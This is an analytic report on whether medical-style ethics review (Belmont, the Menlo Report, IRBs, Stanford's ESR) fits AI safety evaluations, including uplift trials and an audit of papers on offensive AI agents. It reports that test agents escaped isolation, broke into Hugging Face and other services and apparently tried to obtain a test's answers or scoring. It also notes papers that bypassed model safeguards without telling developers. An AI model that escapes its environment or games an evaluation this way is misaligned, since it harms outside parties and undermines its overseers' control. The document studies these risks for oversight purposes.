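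Review can also obstruct safety work. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported on a program in Michigan intensive care units that included a short checklist for inserting catheters. Infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The review board at Johns Hopkins University had treated the project as exempt from full review. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided this was a mistake, and the researchers stopped collecting data. OHRP allowed the work to continue in early 2008, after public criticism. It is unclear whether the interruption protected anyone, because patients were receiving precautions that doctors already recommended.

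The general evidence on burden is weaker than these cases suggest. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) could conclude that review was likely to be burdensome in only one area, research reviewed by several local boards. A fairly direct remedy is to use a single board, which US rules have generally required since 2020 for federally funded research at several institutions. There is also support for change in India, where only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members surveyed in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* wanted to keep separate reviews at every site.

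Defenders reply that the studies of delay miss the main benefit, which is deterrence. A researcher who expects outsiders to read the protocol may never propose an abusive study, so a board can be useful even if it rejects almost nothing. This seems plausible for the worst cases. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Tuskegee study would now have to explain in writing why the participants should go without penicillin. But journals, funders, courts and public attitudes have also changed since 1972, and nobody has separated the boards' contribution from theirs. Deterrence also depends on researchers believing that the board would notice, which is why GAO's fictitious device is worrying. (Some independent boards depend on fees from the companies whose studies they review, which adds a conflict of interest.)

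The other defense is public trust. Emanuel and colleagues argued that independent review assures the public that researchers will treat participants ethically. If this makes people more willing to volunteer, faster recruitment may make up for some of the time spent on review. But trust is valuable only if the review deserves it, because reassurance from a board that misses serious problems could lead people to accept risks they would otherwise have questioned.

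### What to expect of a copy

Copying this system for AI safety evaluations would probably produce more complete documentation and deter some careless work, but it might not prevent much harm. Reviewers would probably come to focus on whatever is easiest to correct, as boards do with consent forms. For example, they might ask for clearer wording in a system card but leave a weak test unchanged.

Delay would be a bigger problem in AI evaluation than in most medical research. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after it published the system card for Fable 5.1. A review that took 286 days, the median in the Veterans Affairs study, would finish long after the model had been replaced. Having several bodies repeat the review would make the delay worse, and they would probably disagree most about new questions, which are common in AI evaluation.

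The surgical evidence is more encouraging about specific precautions. A required check before each cyber test might well have caught AISI's outdated judgment about internet access, provided that one person had to justify the access and another could refuse it. A box marked "internet access considered" would be much less useful.

It should also be easier to find out whether such a review works. For medicine, GAO suggested, among other things, giving boards mock protocols to see whether they identify the key ethical issues. Auditors of AI evaluations could do the same with reports containing deliberate faults, such as a test with too little elicitation, and randomly assign reviewers to use the checklist or work without it. This would measure whether reviewers catch known errors, but not how much harm they prevent. Comparing real evaluations with and without review would come closer to measuring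 prevented harm, but will be much harder once review is compulsory.

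## What happened when the Belmont principles were applied outside medicine?

Computer scientists have borrowed from clinical ethics review several times since 2012. The principles carried over fairly easily, but getting researchers to act on them has been much harder, especially where nobody could reject a paper or withhold funding.

### The Menlo Report

Security researchers study attacks on computers, often on live networks whose users don't know about the research. In 2009 a group of computer scientists, lawyers and government officials began writing ethical guidelines for this work, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The result was *The Menlo Report* (2012), with David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally as lead authors. Like the Belmont Report, it is named after a place where its authors met.

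Dittrich and Kenneally kept all three Belmont principles, along with informed consent, risk-benefit assessment and fair selection of subjects. They added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to find out which laws apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. They thought the Belmont Report already implied this principle under beneficence, but they stated it separately because a single internet study can fall under conflicting laws in several countries, and because researchers often cannot identify everyone their work affects.

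Dittrich and Kenneally also proposed a different test for whether research needs ethical scrutiny. Under the Common Rule, a board first asks whether a study has human subjects. They proposed asking whether it has "human-harming potential". For example, a researcher might run malicious software on a lab computer to see how criminals control it. The study has no human subjects in the ordinary sense, but the software could escape and infect other people's computers. They therefore recommended that researchers begin by listing everyone with a stake in the work, including network owners, users, and criminals who might exploit the published results.

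Consent was harder to apply, because nobody can realistically ask the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers for permission to study the network that criminals have built from them. Dittrich and Kenneally expected researchers to request waivers in such cases. The Common Rule already allowed waivers under certain conditions, including that the research posed minimal risk.

The Menlo Report did not recommend any particular way of enforcing its principles. While it was still a draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow existing privacy law rather than adopt principles that nobody could enforce (EPIC, 2012). *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) later criticized the guidance for staying at a high level and not recommending concrete practices for specific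 activities.

A well-known case shows why the broader test was useful. Researchers wanted to know whether they could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, and they experimented on the live Linux project without its developers' consent. According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers did not realize that they were enrolling participants. When peer reviewers sent them to their IRB, the board decided that the work was not human subjects research. A leading conference accepted the paper, and the researchers withdrew it after the controversy. (One of AISI's agents did something similar to a public software project in 2026, although in that case no researcher had planned it.)

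Security conferences responded by setting up their own ethics committees, and several now point authors to the Menlo Report. To see what difference this had made, Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers published at the four top security conferences in 2024. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report, although 251 discussed something that matched one of its principles. The study found 839 papers that did not discuss ethics. Many of these were theoretical or proposed better system designs, so there may have been little to discuss.

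Of the 116 papers that involved human participants, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about one in five of the other papers. Security researchers mostly discuss ethics where an ordinary IRB would already expect it. The Menlo Report was meant to extend that attention to research that harms people without enrolling them, but it seems to have had limited success.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers and found that they shared no common standard. Many relied on instinct, experience or what their advisers had taught them. The Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived without naming a replacement.

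### Making grant money depend on review

AI researchers tried two stronger methods of enforcement in 2020. The first was to set conditions on publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. But authors submit papers after finishing the research, so the review cannot change how they do it. NeurIPS relaxed the requirement the following year and made it part of a general checklist.

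A second way to enforce ethics review was to tie it to funding. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines AI projects before researchers receive their grants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe it in *ESR* as a response to a gap in the Common Rule, under which IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. For instance, an IRB would check whether a study of a new surveillance tool treated its volunteers properly, but would not consider how a repressive government might use the tool.

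The process has four steps:

1. Researchers attach a short statement to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them.
2. The funder picks the proposals it wants to support on scientific merit and sends them to the ESR.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the field, and another brings a different perspective, such as history or philosophy. They comment and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
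4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision.

Researchers must now explain how their design follows the principles because, in early versions, they tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

One project proposed sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The researchers had written that they would take privacy seriously, but the panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written response that still dealt mainly with data protection, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The promise is a real commitment, but it would do little to stop an employer who had bought the sensors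 from using them for surveillance.

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported all of them. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. The process had influenced the design of their research, according to 58% of respondents. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who had not been asked for a response during the process would do so only if required.

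These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Researchers were judging their own behavior, and they may have wanted to please a body connected to their funder. A third of the projects did not reply. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand, and that some researchers had applied to the program because it included ethics review. When interviewers asked 16 researchers about concrete changes, only four could name any, and six others thought it was too early to say. One of the four had changed the project's main research question, which is a substantial effect.

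The program has since grown, and by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) response to the National Science Foundation. The panel's most common concerns were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). In one case, researchers designing a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel thought their first safeguards were inadequate, and the case led the ESR to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI gives no measure of whether the finished projects did less harm, and GAO found the same gap in IRB review.

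### An audit of papers on offensive AI agents

The most detailed test of the Menlo principles in AI research concerns agents built to attack computer systems. Security teams use these agents to find weaknesses in their own systems, but criminals could use them against other people's. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced such agents, 35 found through a database search and 19 by following citations of two early papers.

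Happe and Cito built their questions by matching the four Menlo principles with requirements that six security conferences had set for 2026. For example, they matched respect for persons with the conferences' rules on ethics boards, which led to the question of whether a board reviewed any study that involved people or outside systems. They added one question that no conference asks, about the effect of future AI models. They then scored each answer as explicit, partial, absent or not applicable.

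| What the paper reports | Menlo principle | Conference requirement | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | All | Titled ethics section | 68% (37% in a separate section) |
| Who is affected, and who benefits | Beneficence | Stakeholder analysis | 100% (56% name more than one group) |
| Good and bad consequences | Beneficence, justice | Benefit and harm analysis | 44% (7% weigh them explicitly) |
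| Possible misuse | Law and public interest | Harm analysis, misuse | 57% |
| Effect of future models | Beneficence | None | 17% (4% mention greater harm) |
| Protection of the experiment and its immediate target | Beneficence, law and public interest | Mitigations | 91% |
| Ethics review | Respect for persons | Ethics board | 1 of 10 relevant papers |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | Law and public interest | Disclosure | 1 of 1 relevant paper |
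| Disclosure of bypassed AI safeguards to the developer | Law and public interest | Disclosure | 0 of 9 relevant papers |
| Restricted release for security reasons | Beneficence, law and public interest | Mitigations | 7% |
| Advice for defenders | Beneficence, law and public interest | Mitigations | 31% (7% specific to AI attackers) |

The main finding is that 57% of the papers recognized the risk of misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted a mitigation as concrete if the paper disclosed a vulnerability or bypass, restricted release for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that recognized the risk, 24 reported no such mitigation. By contrast, almost all of the 54 papers described precautions to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment.

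The size of the gap depends on what counts as a mitigation. Including general security advice raises the share of papers with a mitigation from 15% to 33%. Many teams also kept their code private without giving a reason. If this is treated as a precaution, as in Happe and Cito's most generous assumptions, 70% of papers had a mitigation and 96% recognized the risk. I don't think 70% is the better figure, because teams have many reasons for not publishing code, but the strict figure of 15% probably misses some real precautions.

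The audit scores what the papers report, and Happe and Cito explicitly avoid judging what the researchers did. A team could have warned an AI developer privately and left this out of the paper. Some scores involve judgment. Happe did the main coding, two AI models repeated it, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements. They had co-written five of the 54 papers.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit cannot show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that they do, because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing who might be harmed. They would rather have conferences ask "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" Auditors of AI safety evaluations could ask the same question. It is harder to answer with a paragraph of general concern, and it lets evaluators admit that some harm remains.

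They also recommend involving an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, even if the target's owner has agreed, because an accident could affect someone else. Four of the nine papers they marked down for not reporting ethics review had used dedicated test systems in this way. AISI's incident in July 2026 suggests that involving a board is a sensible precaution.

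### Should there be a Belmont Report for AI?

Two proposals would apply the Belmont principles to AI more generally, but they differ on the law. The first comes from Kristen Greene and four colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *NIST Researchers Suggest Historical Precedent for Ethical AI Research* (2024), they are mainly concerned with people whose data researchers use to train AI systems. Respect for persons would require these people's informed consent, which developers who collect data from the web often lack. Beneficence would require researchers to minimize the risk to them.

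The principle of justice changes more. The Belmont commission worried mostly about researchers wrongly including people in research. Greene and colleagues worry as much about leaving people out, since a face recognition system trained mainly on one group works less well on others.

The proposal is not official NIST guidance, and Greene said the team was advocating "thoughtfulness" rather than more regulation. Private companies could still choose whether to adopt ethics review. The review would also contribute little to safety evaluation, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not in its training data.

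Patton (2025), in *We need a Belmont report for AI*, takes nearly the opposite view of regulation. Patton argues that the Belmont Report mattered because it set a new, legally binding basis for the treatment of patients and research participants, and that the United States therefore needs a similar report for AI and the legal means to enforce it. Patton admits that this would require substantial support from public and private bodies, but points out that American society was also badly divided when Congress set up the Belmont commission.

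The history supports Patton, but federal rules on research with people came before the Belmont Report, so the commission was writing for a system that already had some power. Anyone who writes the principles for AI first, hoping to get that power later, is in a different position.

The Menlo Report is roughly what the Belmont Report would have been without enforcement power. It includes the same three principles and fairly careful guidance on applying them, but 12 years later only 3% of papers at the top security conferences mentioned it by name. The comparison is imperfect because medical researchers also had Tuskegee to remember, and much security research poses no danger to anyone. Still, it makes me doubt that thoughtful guidance alone would change much at an AI company under pressure to release its next model.

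### Is AI development too unlike medicine?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave the best-known reason to expect such efforts to disappoint. He argued that AI development lacks four of the supports that make principles work in medicine: common aims and fiduciary duties, professional history and norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Seven years later, some of these four points hold up better than others.

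Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which is an obligation to put the patients' interests first. Mittelstadt observed that private AI developers owe their users no comparable duty, and this is still largely true in 2026. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies. They found that company cultures favoring innovation and speed were one of the main influences on whether and how researchers dealt with harm to society.

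But this is a weaker objection to copying ethics review than to copying medical ethics as a whole. Clinical researchers aim to produce knowledge, and that aim can conflict with what is best for participants, which is largely why independent boards exist. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study had professional duties to patients, but those duties did not protect the participants. If developers' interests differ from the public's, that seems to me a reason to want outside review.

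**Professional norms.** Mittelstadt's second point is partly out of date. Medicine has had much longer to develop its norms, but computer security shows that a younger field can acquire some. In Sri Ramulu and colleagues' sample, 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, usually so that someone could fix them. That norm has not yet extended to newer problems. Happe and Cito's audit included nine papers that bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Most of the security researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed had no formal training in ethics. Frontier developers now routinely publish system cards, which is a norm of sorts, though companies still have a lot of freedom over what the cards contain.

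Mittelstadt was right that AI lacks proven methods, but the gap is smaller than he implied because medicine's methods are less proven than they look. Medicine has an established route from principles to regulations to a reviewer's worksheet, but nobody has shown how much harm the resulting reviews prevent. AI research has less to work with. The ESR has its survey, and Deng and colleagues designed an impact assessment form with the help of researchers and specialists, then tried it on 15 interns. Both are reasonable starts, but neither comes with evidence of reduced harm.

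**Accountability** has changed the most since 2019. All six conferences in Happe and Cito's audit can reject a paper for failing their ethics rules, the ESR can hold up a grant, and laws in California and the European Union now cover parts of frontier safety testing. Large gaps remain, though. A doctor can lose the license to practice, but there is no license for building or evaluating AI models. One researcher whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about reviewers. The researcher assumed that an IRB would be in real trouble if it approved too many harmful studies, but said the ESR faced no such consequences, so it was unclear how much authority the ESR should have.

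Conferences and grant programs also have power only over people who want to publish or need funding. University researchers usually need both, but a frontier developer can pay for its own research and release a model without submitting a paper to anyone. Conferences and grant programs would therefore have little influence on the decisions that matter most.

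## Who takes the place of the human subject?

An ethics board protects the people whom researchers study, but in most safety evaluations the researchers study a model. The people at risk include volunteers in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person with a task, and the owners of computers that a model attacks when a test goes wrong. They also include the far larger number of people whom the model affects after its release.

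### What counts as research on people

The Common Rule applies only to activities that meet two definitions in section 46.102 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Research* is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and can include testing and evaluation. A *human subject* is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. Interaction includes any communication between the investigator and the subject, and intervention includes changing the subject's environment for research purposes.

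Many safety evaluations meet the first definition, since evaluators who publish a new test want other people to learn from it. A developer who tests one model only to decide whether to release it has a better case that this isn't research. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) deals with a similar argument about collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm. The committee accepted the argument for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original data, but thought that building a tool for wider use needed as much oversight as developing a diagnostic test. Frontier models are clearly meant for wider use.

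Most model tests don't meet the second definition. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 chemistry questions and pays a chemist to grade the answers. The evaluator communicates with the chemist but collects information about the model, which is not a living individual. (Whether a model could ever count as a research subject is a separate question.) The Common Rule would not require a board to review this test, even if all the questions were about nerve agents.

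The answer is less clear for tests that reuse people's data. An evaluator might replay real conversations with a chatbot to see how a new model would have answered. If the conversations are private and identify the users, those users are probably human subjects. The evaluator could object that the research is about the model, not the users. SACHRP rejected a similar objection in the case of researchers who study human faces using pictures from websites. It did not think the regulation was meant to make boards ask whether identifiable private information is "about" someone.

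This reading doesn't help users much, because the Common Rule exempts a lot of research that reuses existing information. One exemption covers publicly available information. Another covers information that researchers record in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, as long as they don't contact the people or try to re-identify them. SACHRP noted that combining datasets can undo this protection, and concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting people adequately.

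The Common Rule also covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It will usually not cover evaluations that a developer pays for itself, even when they have human subjects in the ordinary sense.

### Volunteers in uplift studies

The participants in an uplift study clearly fit the definition of a human subject, because researchers give them tasks, control which tools they can use and record how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory.

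The participants were 153 adults in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that serves as a laboratory tool. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

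The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

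The models may still have helped novices. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those available in late 2026.

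For the participants, the ethics review was much like that of a clinical trial. Advarra, a company that runs review boards, approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants had safety training, gave written consent and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. The Common Rule may not have required any of this, because the two funders Hong and colleagues name, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, are not federal agencies.

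A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous, and authorized publication. This division of labor makes sense because an IRB knows how to judge whether a student might have an accident in the laboratory but has no particular expertise in whether a paper would help a terrorist. But the advisory board was less independent than an IRB should be, because each of the two funders had a representative on it.

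Some uplift studies take place entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific background, who worked on written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. It also recruited 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, most of whom completed a single task. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as having them solve puzzles. A single session at a computer might qualify, but two months of work is probably too long to count as brief.

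### Standards for these trials

An uplift study can treat its participants well and still tell a developer very little. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is an attempt to set common standards. It defines an AI evaluation RCT as a randomized controlled trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome, and it sets out 33 guidelines under five principles:

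1. *Construct validity.* The study measures the ability that matters, not something that is merely easy to score.
2. *Internal validity.* Access to the AI caused the difference between the groups.
3. *External validity.* The researchers state which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
4. *Statistical conclusion validity.* The numbers are strong enough to support the claim.
5. *Transparency, repeatability and verification.* Other people can see what the researchers did and check it.

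Some threats to validity are specific to AI. For example, people in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, or a developer may update the model during the trial. Both problems arose to some extent in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI group gained access to two new models, one only four days before the trial ended. The guidelines favor keeping the model version fixed, which makes the result easier to interpret. But a real novice would switch to the better model, so a fixed version may make the trial less realistic.

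The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the usual 0.05. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, AI users did significantly better at growing cells at the 0.05 level (P = 0.025), but not at the 0.005 level. A strict threshold makes sense in drug research, where a false positive can put a useless drug on the market. In a safety evaluation, a falsely reassuring result may be worse than a false alarm, so auditors should check whether a trial was large enough to detect a worrying effect at least as carefully as they check for false positives.

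They also need to check what a developer means by "uplift". AISI has used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to cause harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Measuring those improvements may involve no human participants.

### Outsiders harmed by a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of experimental models when AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, which investigated independently, thought they were mainly trying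 to find out how the test was scored. On either account, Hugging Face was not the subject of the test.

Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents gained access to four other public services during the same incident.

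None of the people affected was a human subject under the Common Rule, because OpenAI was not trying to learn anything about them. The seven criteria for approval don't clearly protect such people, because the criteria on risk refer only to "subjects". Elsewhere, the regulation requires boards to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but this applies after something has gone wrong.

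Medical research can also injure people who never enrolled. In 1975 the US government began paying reparations to the families of men in the Tuskegee study, including 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) cites this case in arguing that boards should try to reduce risks to outsiders that exceed the ordinary risks of daily life.

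SACHRP suggested that boards consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research causes it, a factor it called *causal proximity*. For instance, if researchers expose a volunteer to an infection and the volunteer passes it to a relative, the relative's illness is a direct result of the research. If the relative then has a rare reaction to an unusual treatment, that reaction is too remote for the board to consider.

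The Hugging Face break-in fits the causal proximity criterion well, since the agents did the damage during the test itself. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it is now in dispute. California sued the company in November 2026, and Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Citing the complaint, Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports, also from the complaint, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Only incidents that came before the attack support the attorney general's claim.

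SACHRP's advice would not have brought the test before a board, because it covered what boards should consider when they review research with human subjects, and the test had none. An uplift study in which volunteers used an AI agent on the open internet would get a review that could take outsiders into account, but the same agent working without volunteers would get no review, even though it could do just as much damage. In this respect, the presence of human subjects is the wrong trigger for review. The Menlo Report's question of whether research could harm people would have covered both cases.

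SACHRP's advice also has limited authority. According to PRIM&R's *SACHRP Committee*, SACHRP's documents did not represent official HHS policy, and the government terminated the committee in March 2025.

Biology has a better model for this kind of risk. Institutions that work with engineered genetic material set up biosafety committees, which assess the danger to staff, public health and the environment. The danger comes from the material, whether or not the research involves human volunteers. A similar committee for cyber evaluations could ask what an agent could reach if it escaped, and who would notice. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was introducing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Such a committee would probably have asked about all three before the test.

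California is instead relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It is seeking court orders, repayment of any improper gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. A successful case might make developers more careful, but a lawsuit after an attack is no substitute for examining the plan beforehand, which is an ethics board's main job.

### Two obstacles to protecting the public

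The largest group at risk is users and everyone else a released model might affect. The first obstacle to protecting them is section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, under which review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in response to this exclusion.

SACHRP thought this limit useful because such effects are speculative and depend on a long chain of events. Its example was a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should consider whether the study might directly stigmatize their families, but not whether it might lead politicians to put such families under surveillance.

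The same committee was more critical when it came to AI. It thought the most important harms of AI research fell on groups, but it expected most boards to read the exclusion as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. It also noted that the rules let a board count the benefits of new knowledge to society but not the harm that applying it may cause. In an uplift study, a board could give credit for helping governments prepare for biological attacks, but would probably have to ignore the chance that the published results would help an attacker.

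The exclusion may not cover the release of a model, but a cautious board would probably decide that it does and that the release is outside its remit. An evaluation affects the public mainly by persuading a developer that a release is safe, which looks very much like "applying knowledge" gained in the research. One could argue the opposite, because a model that helps someone write malware causes harm through its own abilities, not through anything the evaluators learned.

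The second obstacle is a gap in the Belmont Report. In its third footnote, the national commission "specifically declines to make any policy determination" about social experimentation. The commission thought the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, so it left the question of whether and how to review social experiments to one of its successors. Federal regulators have mostly removed one kind of social experiment from review. The Common Rule exempts federal projects that study or test changes to public benefit programs, although the responsible agency must list each project publicly before it begins.

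### Is a release an experiment?

Linnet Taylor argues that members of the public are already research subjects in all but name. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor describes technology companies that treat whole populations as laboratories, for example by testing biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. Software companies are also used to releasing unfinished products and watching what users do with them. Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case, and mentions lawyers who filed AI-written briefs with invented citations. In Taylor's view, regulators leave much of the responsibility for safety to individuals, even though those individuals are the subjects of the experiment.

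The Belmont Report supports this argument less than one might expect, because under its definition an activity is not research merely because it is new or untested. A company that releases a risky model to make money, with no plan to produce generalizable knowledge, is not doing research, though it may be reckless.

A release is also not practice in the commission's sense, because it does not aim only at the well-being of one patient or client. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) describes Belmont as using a "segregation model", which treats research and practice as separate activities. This model works for a doctor, who is usually either treating a patient or studying one, but it has no obvious place for a company that sells the same product to millions of strangers.

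Two other parts of the Belmont Report are more helpful to Taylor. The commission wanted radically new procedures to become the object of formal research at an early stage, to find out whether they were safe and effective. It also said that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed, and developers do sometimes add such an element. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random 1% of its users for a month, keeps everyone else on the old one, and compares how often each group receives dangerous medical advice, intending to publish the results. These users probably are human subjects, because the company is testing a hypothesis by changing what they experience, though the Common Rule would still apply only if there were a federal connection. If the company instead gave everyone the new model and then collected complaints, this would be much harder to call research, although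 more people would be exposed to the same risk.

It seems wrong that a company could avoid scrutiny by taking the less careful approach. This is a better argument for reviewing releases than the claim that every release is an experiment. The ethical problem is that people face a risk they did not choose, whether or not anyone wants to learn from the release.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions for introducing technologies when people have too little experience with them to judge the risks and benefits. These include containing the risks, scaling up gradually, monitoring the effects and being able to stop. The conditions can apply to a release even if it doesn't count as research under Belmont. A developer that first gives a model to a few vetted organizations and watches for problems partly meets them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow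 anyone to run it, can't meet the condition of being able to stop, because nobody can recall the copies. Van de Poel also asks that the people exposed be informed and able to withdraw, which raises the problem of consent.

Ethics boards have begun to adapt to AI, but mostly for narrower systems. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, note that AI shifts risk from individual subjects to the larger populations that AI-driven decisions affect. Their framework matches the level of review to a system's stage of development and likely effect on people. They report that more than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, but their evidence that it works is feedback from reviewers, and they did not measure harm prevented.

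Under this framework, researchers must first state what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting, and what decisions people may not base on its output. Eto and colleagues want the answers to name a particular function instead of a "general capability", and a target population narrower than "everyone". This works for software that marks the edges of tumors on scans for surgeons. The developer of a frontier model would have to answer that it does almost anything for almost anyone in almost any setting, which would give a board little to assess.

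### Whom the existing rules cover

| Group | Human subjects under the Common Rule? | What an ethics board can do |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in uplift studies | Yes | Review the whole study, if it has a federal connection or the researchers ask |
| People whose conversations evaluators reuse | If identifiable and private, but often exempt | Mostly check privacy |
| Outsiders harmed during a test | No | Consider them only if the study also has human subjects |
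| Users in a controlled comparison of models | Probably | Review the comparison, on the same terms as an uplift study |
| Other users and the public | No | Nothing about the effects of release |

Only the volunteers in uplift studies get anything like the protection that patients have in a clinical trial, and even that often depends on whether the researchers choose to ask for ethics review. These volunteers are few and face fairly ordinary risks, so the review is strongest where the potential harm is smallest.

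Extending review to protect outsiders would be a fairly small change. The harm happens during the test, evaluators can often foresee it, and most of the precautions, such as isolation and monitoring, are familiar. A rule that required review whenever a test could seriously harm someone, with or without a human subject, would cover most such cases. Protecting the public after a release is a different kind of task, because boards would have to judge the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from their review, for a product whose uses nobody can list in advance.

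## What could take the place of informed consent?

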